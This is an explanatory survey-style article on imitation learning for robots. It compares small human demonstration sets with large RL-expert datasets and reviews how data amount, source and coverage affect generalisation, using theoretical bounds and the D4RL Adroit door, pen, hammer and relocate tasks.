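# Imitation learning from a few human demonstrations or from large expert datasets: how the amount and source of data affect generalisation

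## Imitation learning and the ways its data can differ

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of a person or another program doing it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces its simplest method to the late 1980s, when the early self-driving system ALVINN learned to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The main alternative is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Imitation learning avoids most of that trial and error but depends on the records it learns from.

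Imitation learning datasets vary widely in size and source. One robotics group may have a few dozen attempts by a person at the controls, while another has a million steps logged from a program already trained with reinforcement learning. Both groups want a learner that copes with situations outside its data. Whether it does depends on how much data it had, where the data came from and what the data happened to include, and these three factors are easy to confuse.

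### A robot hand and a door

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for learning from fixed records, includes a task in which a simulated robot hand must undo a latch and open a door. The data for this task include 25 human attempts and a much larger set from a trained program.

The program controlling the hand reads the state (the joint angles, the position of the handle, how far the door has moved) many times a second, and each time sends an action to the joints. The policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, is the rule that gives the action, expressed as the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A transition is one recorded step, consisting of a state, the action taken and the state that followed. A trajectory is the sequence of transitions from one attempt, and a demonstration is a trajectory recorded for a learner to imitate.

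Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a trajectory $\tau$ as

$$p_\pi(\tau)=d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $d_0$ gives the chance of each starting state, and $T$, the physics, gives the chance of each next state given the current state and action. The policy chooses the action at every step, so different policies lead to different states. A learner trains on the states its demonstrator visited but must act in the states its own actions lead to. The difference between these two distributions of states is called distribution shift, and it is the central difficulty of imitation learning.

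### Behavioural cloning and two alternatives

Behavioural cloning (BC) treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the right answers. Given $N$ recorded state–action pairs, it adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i).$$

The objective rewards a policy for assigning high probability to the demonstrator's actions. The loss is about 0.1 when the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 when it gives a probability of 0.01, so the objective heavily penalises a policy that confidently disagrees with the demonstrator.

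The formula does not measure whether the door opens. Suppose a demonstration lasts 200 steps and the hand spends 10 of them on the latch. Those 10 steps make up a twentieth of the average, so a policy that is excellent everywhere else can have a low loss and never open the door. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) aptly write in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* that BC treats its data as an "undistinguished collection" of pairs, since the average does not depend on the order of the steps. The average also covers only recorded states. If the hand slips and the fingers end up somewhere no demonstration went, training has not directly constrained the next action, and a small mistake can lead to a larger one. Theorists have worked out bounds on how fast this compounding error grows with the length of the task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that low imitation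 error does not guarantee success once the policy is acting on its own.

Adversarial imitation deals with this by letting the learner practise. In the version that Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, a discriminator network learns to tell the learner's state–action pairs from the expert's, while the policy learns by RL to produce pairs that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the expert's. The method did well with few demonstrations, but it needed about as much interaction with the simulator as RL had needed to train the experts.

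Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed dataset, with no new interaction, but the dataset includes rewards and the goal is to maximise total reward. The learned policy can therefore outperform the demonstrator, for instance by joining the good half of one trajectory to the good half of another. This requires estimating the outcomes of actions the data may not contain, which Levine and colleagues describe as answering "what if" questions. Distribution shift makes these estimates unreliable where the policy departs from the data.

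### Amount, source and coverage

"More data" can mean more trajectories or more transitions, and the number of transitions per trajectory differs from study to study. Ho and Ermon used trajectories of about 50 state–action pairs. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, recorded a two-armed robot 50 times a second, so an attempt of 8 to 14 seconds produced 400 to 700 steps. Twenty-five demonstrations would therefore contain about 1,250 pairs in the first case and at least 10,000 in the second. The second learner would not have eight times as much useful data, because frames a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly identical. Transition counts therefore overstate how much a learner can learn from a dataset, especially when the recording rate is high.

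Source means who or what produced the data: a person, a policy trained with RL (an RL expert), a hand-written script, or software that adapts human demonstrations. The labels "human" and "machine" each cover data of varying quality. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected one human dataset from a single experienced operator and another from six operators of mixed skill. Their machine-generated data came from copies of an RL policy saved at intervals during its training, so it mixes good and poor behaviour rather than recording only an expert's. They could produce this data for only two of their five simulated tasks, because RL failed on the others even after substantial tuning. Any comparison of RL experts with people is similarly limited to tasks that RL can solve.

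Coverage is how much of the range of states, scenes and tasks that a policy meets in use appears in its training data. Mandlekar and colleagues use dataset size as a proxy for coverage. This is reasonable when every new demonstration starts from a newly sampled scene, but it can be badly misleading in other cases.

Suppose a door handle can be anywhere along a 50 cm stretch of wall, and each attempt to open the door takes 200 steps. An RL expert opens the door 5,000 times from one starting scene, with the handle at the 25 cm mark, which gives a million transitions. A person opens it 25 times, with the handle at 1 cm, 3 cm, 5 cm and so on up to 49 cm, which gives 5,000 transitions. If a learner can manage any handle within 1 cm of one in its data, the person's data covers all 50 cm, while the expert's covers 2 cm, or 4% of the range, despite having 200 times as many transitions. If the expert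 and the simulator are both deterministic, all 5,000 of the expert's trajectories are identical, so its million transitions include only 200 different ones.

The example leaves out an advantage that the RL expert's data can have. If the expert's actions are slightly random, its 5,000 attempts stray from the same path in different ways, and together they show how to recover from many small errors. The person's single attempt at each position may show no recoveries. Coverage of different scenes is therefore separate from coverage around the path within one scene, and a dataset can have much of one and little of the other.

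The amount, source and coverage of the data tend to vary together. When one learner trains on 25 human trajectories and another trains on a large set of RL-expert trajectories, any of the three could explain a difference in their scores.

### The demonstrator who stops to think

The source of the data matters partly because people differ from trained policies in more than how noisy their actions are. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says behavioural cloning (BC) assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the state determines the right action. People often break the second assumption.

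Suppose the demonstrator brings a hand to the latch, stops for a second to think, and then turns it. At 50 frames a second, the recording has about 50 frames labelled "stay still", followed by a nearly identical frame labelled "turn". Only the time spent thinking distinguishes them, and the state does not include it. This behaviour is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the past, or on a hidden plan, as well as on the current state. A policy that sees only the current state learns to stay still with probability 50/51. If it always takes the most likely action, it never turns the latch. Zhao and colleagues reported this kind of failure in the methods they compared with their own. Robots using those methods could "pause indefinitely" in certain states.

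One remedy is to give the policy a memory. Mandlekar and colleagues tested this on a task where two simulated arms hand over a hammer. With data from their experienced operator, plain BC succeeded 17% of the time, while BC with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, succeeded 71% of the time. But memory doesn't reliably help. With camera images as input, the gap on the same task was much smaller (55% against 72%), and on their hardest task, with exact object positions as input, the recurrent version did worse than plain BC.

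Another remedy is action chunking, or predicting a short sequence of actions and carrying it out before observing again. A two-second chunk that begins anywhere in the one-second pause also contains the turn of the latch, so the hand moves. Zhao and colleagues varied the chunk length in two simulated tasks, each with human and with scripted data. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 steps, and fell slightly for longer ones. Pauses can't account for all of that gain, because half of the data came from a script and because chunks of 100 steps require a hundredth as many decisions, which gives errors fewer chances to compound. Longer chunks also have a drawback, since their later actions rest on an old observation. *Physical AI* therefore distinguishes the number of steps a policy predicts from the number it executes before observing again.

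People also solve the same problem in different ways. For example, one demonstrator may reach a door handle from the left and another from the right. Behaviour is multimodal when several quite different actions are each likely in the same state. A learner that outputs a single action and minimises squared error will tend towards the average of those actions, which here drives the fingertips straight into the end of the handle. This problem comes more from the form of the policy than from the BC objective, because a policy that can assign probability 0.5 to "left" and 0.5 to "right" satisfies the objective without averaging. *Physical AI* adds that chunking does not solve the problem by itself, since a learner can average two sequences as easily as two actions.

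Wang (2025) argues in *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* that a greater variety of actions for the same input should help a policy generalise. The argument concerns an upper bound on the error and is not backed by a robot experiment, so it does not settle the question, but it is a reason not to assume that data with more consistent actions is better.

Data from non-human sources can have these properties too. An RL expert is usually a network that maps the current state to an action, and its records contain no pauses for thought. But Fu and colleagues also include maze data from hand-written controllers that keep track of the waypoints they have reached, so those records are non-Markovian.

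### Four meanings of "generalise"

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures generalisation by a gap: the 2021 survey subtracts a policy's average return in the test settings from its return in the training settings. The number needs some care, since a policy that never opens any door has a gap of zero. It also depends entirely on which settings are in the test, and researchers use the word "generalise" for at least four kinds:

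- New starting states in the same environment. It is the same door, but the handle is a few centimetres to the left.
- New levels, objects or scenes. The door has a round knob instead of a lever, or it is in another room.
- Changed dynamics or appearance. The hinge has become stiff, or the door is now red.
- Situations where the demonstrator's aim calls for different behaviour. Every door in the data opened with a push, and this one needs a pull.

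Much of the evidence on imitation learning concerns new starting states. When Zhao and colleagues report 96% success at putting a battery into a remote control, the remote's starting position varies along a 15 cm line, while the robot, table and task stay the same. The result doesn't show whether the robot could do this with other remotes. Repeating demonstrations with the same objects and scenes may be an inefficient way to prepare a robot for new ones. *Physical AI* cites a study whose results favour collecting data in new conditions once repetition brings diminishing returns.

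A policy should ignore changes in appearance but adapt to changes in dynamics. A red door needs the same movements as a white one, while a stiff hinge needs more force, even though the camera may show no difference. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) bases its classification on this distinction. It calls a change visual if the initial images differ, semantic if the language instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would act differently; one change can be more than one of these. A new coat of paint is only visual, a heavier door is only behavioural, and a moved handle is both, since the fingers have to go somewhere else.

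By that definition, even the mildest test on the list is behavioural. The push-or-pull case is harder because the demonstrations don't include the required behaviour, so the learner would have to work out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Toyer and colleagues built their benchmark, a set of block-pushing tasks in a flat simulated world, to test this. All the demonstrations of a task start from one fixed arrangement, and separate tests change the positions, colours, shapes or number of the blocks, or the friction and motor strength. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as randomly shifting and recolouring the training images, trained the policies to ignore narrow changes in their visual input but were not enough where the new arrangement required substantially different behaviour.

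More demonstrations of the same kind would not obviously help there. A thousand recordings of a hand pushing a door open fit the aims "get the door open" and "push the flat thing in front of you" equally well. The two aims lead to different actions only when a door needs pulling, and the data includes no such door.

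## What learning theory predicts about the number and source of demonstrations

Theorists have mostly studied how well a policy performs in the same environment that its demonstrations came from, which is an easier problem than generalising to a new one. They derive upper bounds on how much worse the learner can do than its demonstrator. Each bound depends on assumptions about the demonstrator that people and RL experts satisfy to different degrees, so the results are relevant to the source of the data as well as the amount.

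### How small mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical bound for BC. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ per step, averaged over the states the expert visits. The bound then follows from a short argument:

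- Until its first disagreement, the learner does exactly what the expert would have done, so it pays the same cost.
- The chance of at least one disagreement by any given step is at most the sum of the chances at all the steps, which is $T\epsilon$.
- After a disagreement the learner may be in unfamiliar states, so assume the worst, an extra cost of 1 at every step.
- The expected extra cost at each step is therefore at most $T\epsilon$, and there are $T$ steps.

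Writing $J$ for the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ for the expert,

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(\text{disagreement by step }t)\;\le\;T\cdot T\epsilon\;=\;T^2\epsilon .$$

For a door-opening attempt of 200 steps, $\epsilon=0.01$ gives a bound of $200^2\times 0.01=400$, which is useless because the total cost of an attempt cannot exceed 200. With $\epsilon=0.0001$ the bound is 4, but the policy must match the expert 9,999 times out of 10,000. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the extra cost would be only $T\epsilon$, which is 2 at $\epsilon=0.01$.

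The bound is somewhat loose. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) calculates the expected number of steps lost by a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ at every step and never recovers. This learner makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and loses the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. For the 200-step door task, the expected loss is about 114 steps when $\epsilon=0.01$ and about 2 when $\epsilon=0.0001$. So a policy that is 99% accurate on held-out demonstrations could still lose more than half of each attempt on average, if no mistake is recoverable. Many real mistakes are recoverable, and for those the $T^2$ in the bound is much too pessimistic.

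### Asking the expert again

One remedy is to collect data in the states the learner reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which does this in rounds. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. In each round, it runs the current policy, has the expert give the right action for every state the policy reached, adds these answers to the dataset, and retrains on all the data.

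To see why this helps, suppose the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert then takes over. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action. This raises the total cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert in that state, and then by at most $u$, the largest increase that one wrong action can cause when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Moving the handover from the first step to the last makes $T$ such changes, so the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$.

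If the expert can correct any slip within about 5 steps, $u$ is about 5, and an error rate of 0.01 gives a bound of 10 instead of 400. If one slip jams the door permanently, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. $\epsilon$ now measures disagreement with the expert on the states the learner visits. Those states may be harder to fit than the expert's, so the two values of $\epsilon$ need not be equal.

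DAgger needs an expert who is still available during training, which favours machine demonstrators because an RL expert is a program that can label as many states as a researcher likes. Ross and colleagues did use a person as the expert for a kart-racing game, and a near-optimal planner for Super Mario Bros. But Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* that switching control at random between a person and a robot feels unnatural to the person and makes their actions noisier.

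### How many trajectories

Researchers can choose the number of demonstrations in advance, but not the error rate $\epsilon$, so it is more practical to ask how the extra cost falls as the number of trajectories, $n$, grows.

Rajaraman and colleagues analysed the simplest case, called tabular, in which there are finitely many states, $|\mathcal S|$ in total, and knowing the expert's action in one state reveals nothing about any other. BC then has an expected extra cost of at most about $|\mathcal S|T^2/n$. The factor $|\mathcal S|/n$ reflects the chance of meeting a state that no demonstration visited, and $T^2$ reflects compounding errors. They also proved that no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if it can query the expert while practising. This is consistent with the result for DAgger, whose advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable. Knowing how the environment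 responds to actions lowers $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$ or better.

With 1,000 states and 200 steps, and ignoring constants, the formula requires ten million trajectories to bring the extra cost down to 4. Nobody collects data on that scale for such a small problem. Neural networks need fewer trajectories because they apply what they learn in one state to similar ones, which the tabular assumption rules out.

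Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, allow for such sharing. They replace the list of states with a set $\Pi$ of policies that the learner could end up with, and they show that BC with the logarithmic loss (the objective given earlier) can avoid dependence on $T$ altogether. Their result needs three conditions. The set $\Pi$ must contain the expert's own policy. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as practically all neural policies do, so that $\Pi$ doesn't grow with the length of the task. And the total reward for an attempt must lie between 0 and some fixed $R$. For a deterministic expert, with $J$ now standing for reward, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

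$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the only reward is 1 for an open door, $R$ is 1 and a door that takes 2,000 steps needs no more demonstrations than one that takes 200. If every step earns a reward, $R$ grows with $T$ and so does the bound, but linearly rather than quadratically.

Errors compound in the older analysis because it bounded the average error per step and then multiplied it by the number of steps twice, once because the policy can err at any step and once because an error can affect every step after it. Foster and colleagues avoid this by analysing whole trajectories. A policy that is likely to disagree with the expert somewhere in a trajectory assigns low probability to the recorded trajectories, so training on enough of them rules it out. The chance of a disagreement is the same whether the expert or the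 learner is in control, because they visit the same states until they first disagree. A trajectory with a disagreement loses at most $R$ in total reward, however long it is.

If $\Pi$ contains a million policies, with $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about $140/n$. It depends on the number of trajectories $n$, not the number of transitions. For the 5,000 trajectories of the RL expert in the earlier example, the bound is 0.028. For 25 demonstrations it is 5.6, which guarantees nothing about a quantity that cannot exceed 1, though this does not mean that 25 demonstrations will fail. Real networks can represent far more than a million policies, so they would need more trajectories for the same guarantee.

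The theorem covers the effect of the number of demonstrations, with their source held fixed. It assumes that test attempts start from the same distribution as the demonstrations, so it doesn't address how well a policy handles starting conditions the demonstrations leave out. If a policy is trained on 5,000 recordings of an RL expert with the handle in one place, the theorem gives an excellent guarantee only for a handle in that place.

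Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with experts trained by RL on a simulated two-legged walker and on the Atari game BeamRider. As they lengthened the tasks, the learner's shortfall stayed level on the walker and shrank slightly on BeamRider. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports the opposite in a setting where the expert has the full state and the learner has only partial observations. There, BC's error grew strongly with the horizon, and DAgger's grew less. The results probably differ because the second setting violates the condition that $\Pi$ contains the expert. The paper suggests that this mismatch, rather than a shortage of data, may be the more fundamental reason BC does badly on long tasks. This matters for learning from people because human behaviour is often non-Markovian, and a person may notice things the robot's cameras miss. A policy that maps the current image to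 an action therefore often cannot represent what the person is doing, and extra demonstrations cannot fix that.

### Continuous actions

All the results so far count how often the learner disagrees with the expert, which makes sense for a game controller with a few buttons. But a robot joint takes a continuous command, so a learner that sends 0.501 when the expert sends 0.500 has disagreed. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that for some simple families of expert, a learner can bring its average error down to about $1/n$ and still disagree with the expert practically all the time. The error rate $\epsilon$ is then practically 1, so the classical bound gives no useful guarantee.

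Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a small error on the training data can become exponentially larger during execution. They construct tasks in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the environment itself damps out disturbances, yet the learner's error over $T$ steps of execution is at least about $1.05^T$ times its error on the training data, up to a ceiling. Over 200 steps, that is a factor of about 17,000. This lower bound applies to every method, including offline RL, that trains on expert data alone and produces a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. If the environment can amplify disturbances on its own, the factor becomes $2^T$ and no choice of policy avoids it.

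A one-dimensional version of their argument shows where the trouble comes from. Let $x$ be the hand's distance from the demonstrated path, and let the next distance be $\xi\rho x+a$, where $a$ is the action, $\rho$ is slightly more than 1, and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The learner doesn't know which. The expert never leaves the path, so every recorded step has $x=0$ and $a=0$, and the data look the same in both cases. Near the path, a smooth policy behaves like $a=kx$ for some number $k$. Each step then multiplies the distance by $k+\rho$ or by $k-\rho$, depending on the sign, and one of these is always at least $\rho$ in size. Whatever the learner picks, its errors grow exponentially in one of the two worlds. (The formal proof needs more dimensions, so that the environment can be stable when left alone.)

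A single demonstration that started slightly off the path would have revealed the sign by showing how the expert corrects itself. No number of perfect demonstrations provides this coverage around the path. Conversely, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert corrects disturbances and the recorded states are sufficiently spread out around its path, errors in plain behavioural cloning compound only to a limited extent, with a bound that grows linearly in $T$. Slight randomness during recording can produce that spread.

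These are worst cases, and the theorem proves that such tasks exist, not that they are common. The two-legged walker in Foster and colleagues' experiment also has continuous actions, but longer tasks did not hurt its performance. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on their own construction, the policies' error when run on the task rose during training even as their error on held-out expert data fell, so validation loss can be a misleading way to choose a policy.

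Besides better data, changes to the actions or the policy can avoid the lower limit. Rounding actions to a finite set looks like the simplest option. The rounding error can itself compound, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses how to control it. More elaborate policies, such as action chunking, also help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that predicting actions from past states also reduces compounding.

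### Demonstrators who vary

Most of these bounds assume a deterministic expert, but people rarely repeat themselves exactly, and some experts trained with RL sample their actions from a learned distribution. Foster and colleagues extend their analysis to experts that are not deterministic, and the guarantee weakens from a rate of $1/n$ to $1/\sqrt n$. Halving the shortfall then takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

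The size of this penalty depends on the variance in expected reward caused by the demonstrator's random choices. Someone who reaches the handle from the left or the right equally often, with equal success, adds nothing to this variance, while someone who fumbles the latch on one attempt in ten adds a good deal. Multimodal behaviour is therefore harmless in this analysis when all the modes work equally well, provided that $\Pi$ includes policies that can represent several modes. A network that outputs one averaged action cannot represent them.

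Non-Markovian behaviour causes more trouble. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) note in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that the action frequencies in a dataset define an ordinary state-based policy even if the demonstrator had a memory. In the earlier latch example, a learner that samples from this policy, instead of always taking the most likely action, eventually turns the latch. But because the learner can't remember how long it has paused, the wait is random and exceeds 200 frames in about one attempt in fifty.

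Imitation is harder when the learner should do better than its demonstrator by leaving out the slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a noisy expert who takes the right action with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise draws one from a noise distribution. To match the expert without slips on a task of $T$ steps, a learner that has only recorded trajectories needs a number of them that in the worst case grows as $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, even if it knows the noise distribution exactly. For 200 steps, a slip rate of 1% multiplies the requirement by about 8, and a rate of 5% multiplies it by about 32,000. The increase is so large because, at a 5% slip rate, only about one attempt in 29,000 contains no slip, and if a slip leads somewhere irrelevant, the data rarely include the later part of the task done properly.

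A learner that can query the same noisy expert about states it has reached needs only polynomially many rounds, about $T^2$ in the general case. Sriraman and colleagues tested this with small language models that added 31 numbers step by step. With a clean expert, BC learned fastest. With 20% noise per step, BC learned nothing even after more than a million interactions with the expert, while the online method reached perfect accuracy. The test was harsh because the expert produced only noise after its first slip, whereas a person who makes a mistake usually tries again.

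Another reason to separate RL experts from people is that a researcher can often remove an RL expert's randomness by making it take its most likely action every time, and can query it for actions as many times as needed. Researchers usually can't do either with a file of human demonstrations.

### Consistent actions and varied states

The results pull in two directions. Variation in the demonstrator's actions makes imitation harder, yet variation in the states they visit protects against compounding errors. Belkhale and colleagues put both into one account of data quality. They define the quality of a dataset by how closely the states visited by the trained policy match the states visited by the demonstrator, and they prove that

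$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_{\pi},\rho_{\pi^*})\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(T-t)\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho^t_{\pi}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ is the distribution of states that policy $\pi$ visits, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The term inside the expectation, which they call action divergence, is the gap between the learner's actions and the demonstrator's. The factor $T-t$ gives early mistakes more weight than late ones. They conclude that demonstrators should act consistently, which is the opposite of what Wang inferred from a different error bound.

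Belkhale and colleagues separated the two kinds of variation in experiments on two simulated tasks, steering a point around an obstacle and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They wrote scripts to solve the tasks, then added noise either to the environment or to the script's own actions. Both kinds of noise push the script off its path, but the script responds to environment noise with a correct action, whereas noise in its actions becomes part of what the learner trains on. The researchers matched the two so that the recorded states had the same spread, which left the reliability of the actions as the main difference.

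Noise in the environment generally helped, but on the nut task with 200 demonstrations, success began to fall once the noise was large enough to spread the data too thinly. Noise in the actions was only moderately worse than environment noise when data was plentiful, because the errors average out, but it was much worse with few demonstrations (10 for the point task, 50 for the nut task). Human demonstration datasets are usually small, so sloppy actions do more harm in them than they would in a large dataset.

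They also work out how quickly data becomes too thin. Suppose noise of size $\sigma$ disturbs each of $d$ state dimensions, and the learner copes with any state within a distance $r$ of a recorded one in every dimension. Given $N$ recorded next states, the chance that a new one is close enough is

$$1-\Big(1-\operatorname{erf}\big(\tfrac{r}{2\sigma}\big)^{d}\Big)^{N}.$$

Belkhale and colleagues infer that adding data improves coverage more than reducing noise does, but this seems to depend on the number of dimensions. With six dimensions ($d=6$) and noise $\sigma=r$, the chance of coverage is 40% with 25 samples and 98% with 200. Doubling the noise cuts the 98% to about 9%, and restoring it would take roughly 45 times as much data.

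The evidence from human demonstrations is less clear-cut. Belkhale and colleagues measured human datasets for two of Mandlekar and colleagues' tasks, the nut task and one involving a can. The experienced operator's datasets contain 200 demonstrations each and the others contain 100, so the first column differs from the rest in the amount of data as well as the operator's skill.

| | Experienced operator | Better group | Okay group | Worse group |
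|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut: success of BC (%) | 58 | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Nut: action variance | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.061 |
| Nut: steps per demonstration | 150 | 190 | 250 | 350 |
| Can: success of BC (%) | 96 | 56 | 40 | 22 |
| Can: action variance | 0.051 | 0.066 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| Can: steps per demonstration | 115 | 140 | 180 | 300 |

Demonstration length correlates with success in both tasks, but action variance does not, and on the nut task the worst-performing group had the lowest variance. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that their measure, which compares actions one step at a time, misses larger inconsistencies such as gripping different parts of the nut. That is plausible, but it means the evidence that consistency helps comes mainly from the scripted experiments.

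If BC needs examples of correct actions in off-path states, they can be produced deliberately. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random disturbances to the demonstrator's commands during recording. The robot carries out the disturbed command, but the dataset keeps the intended one. The demonstrator drifts off the path and has to steer back, which gives the learner examples of recovery with labels that don't contain the added noise. In Belkhale and colleagues' terms, this is noise in the environment, which is the useful kind.

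The amount of noise matters, and DART tunes it to resemble the errors of the policy being trained. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) explains this formally with a bound on the distribution shift, which shrinks as the disturbed demonstrations come to resemble the learner's own trajectories. When human demonstrators taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, Laskey and colleagues found that DART improved on BC by an average of 62%. On a simulated humanoid, DART lowered the reward earned during data collection by only 5%, whereas the half-trained policies that DAgger has to run earned 80% less than the demonstrator. DART thus provides some of DAgger's benefit without running a poor policy during data collection. However, the noise must be added while the demonstrations are being recorded, so DART cannot be applied to an existing dataset.

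### When noisy data with rewards beats expert data

Kumar and colleagues asked when the rewards in its dataset make offline RL a better choice than BC. They assume a finite list of states and a total reward of at most 1, as in a task that either succeeds or fails. Their key quantity, $C^*$, is the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy would visit a state–action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. It equals 1 for perfect expert data and grows as the data strays from what an optimal policy would do. With $N$ transitions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfalls are at most

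$$\text{BC: }\;\frac{(C^*-1)\,T}{2}+\frac{|\mathcal S|T}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{offline RL: }\;\sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|T}{N}}+\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|T}{N}.$$

When $C^*=1$, the first term of BC's bound is zero and no method can improve on the remaining term in the worst case, so using rewards brings no general advantage. When $C^*$ exceeds 1, the first term does not shrink with more data. For a 200-step task, it reaches 1, the entire reward, at $C^*=1.01$. Offline RL's bound, however, keeps falling towards zero as data increases, and is about 0.07 with 1,000 states, a hundred million transitions and $C^*=2$.

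On the same numbers, BC with perfect expert data has a bound of 0.002. These general formulas therefore give offline RL a better bound than BC on the same noisy data, but they don't show that offline RL on noisy data beats BC on expert data. Kumar and colleagues make that stronger claim for data that is noisy enough, particularly for long tasks. Noisy data contains more of the states a learner might reach by mistake, and the learner can use the rewards to tell which actions there lead to success. They also find that offline RL can do better even on expert data if there are only a few critical states, where the learner must act as the expert did. Opening a door is arguably an example, because the hand can approach in many ways but the latch has to turn. BC gives equal weight to imitating the approach and the turn.

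Kumar and colleagues found that offline RL could outperform BC given equal amounts of expert data, though this took careful tuning. Their experiments covered grid worlds, robotic manipulation, mazes and Atari games, with data from people, scripts and RL policies. They acknowledge that BC did better in earlier comparisons, including Mandlekar and colleagues'. Offline RL also requires recorded rewards, which many human datasets lack.

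### Guarantees for new environments

Nearly all of these results assume that the physics and the distribution of starting states stay the same as in training. Kumar and colleagues' $C^*$ can account for a change in starting states between recording and use, which raises it above 1 even for a flawless expert. But if the data omits a needed state entirely, $C^*$ is infinite and no guarantee remains. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) addresses changed physics, using a learner that may stop instead of acting. It assumes access to trajectories from the new environment, though without the expert's actions.

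*Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) does bound the cost in environments the learner has never met. It uses a technique from statistics called PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Instead of one policy, the learner produces a probability distribution $P$ over policies, and compares it with a reference distribution $P_0$ that it fixed beforehand. Suppose it then measures the average cost of $P$ in $m$ training environments, on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard form of the bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

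$$\text{expected cost in a new environment}\;\le\;\text{average training cost}+\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

The learner builds $P_0$ from the demonstrations, then practises in further environments and adjusts $P$ to minimise the right-hand side. Good demonstrations help because the learner can then achieve a low cost with a $P$ close to $P_0$, which keeps the divergence small.

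The guarantee tightens as $m$, the number of training environments, increases. With $\delta=0.01$ and a divergence of 10, the square-root term falls from 0.58 for 25 environments to 0.14 for 500. A thousand more demonstrations at a single door do not increase $m$. The learner also has to try out its policies and measure how well they perform. The guarantee applies only if the training environments and the new one are drawn independently from the same distribution. It covers average performance over that distribution, including pull doors if one door in ten needs pulling, but it gives no assurance about a pull door if every door in the distribution opens with a push.

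## The Adroit benchmark: 25 human trajectories and up to a million transitions from a trained policy

The task in which a simulated hand has to undo a latch is one of four in Adroit, which is part of D4RL. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues designed the tasks in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), and Fu and colleagues adapted them for learning from fixed datasets. Each task comes with 25 trajectories labelled "human" and a set of RL-expert data with roughly a hundred times as many transitions. BC does far better with the larger set on every task, but the two sets differ in much more than size.

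### The tasks and the datasets

The hand has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom, and each action gives a desired position for every joint. The simulator randomises part of the scene at the start of every attempt.

- Pen: turn a pen in the hand until it matches a random target orientation.
- Hammer: pick up a hammer and drive a nail all the way into a board. The nail's position varies.
- Door: undo a latch and swing the door open until it touches a stopper. The door's position varies, and the policy receives no explicit information about the latch.
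- Relocate: carry a ball to a target. The positions of both vary.

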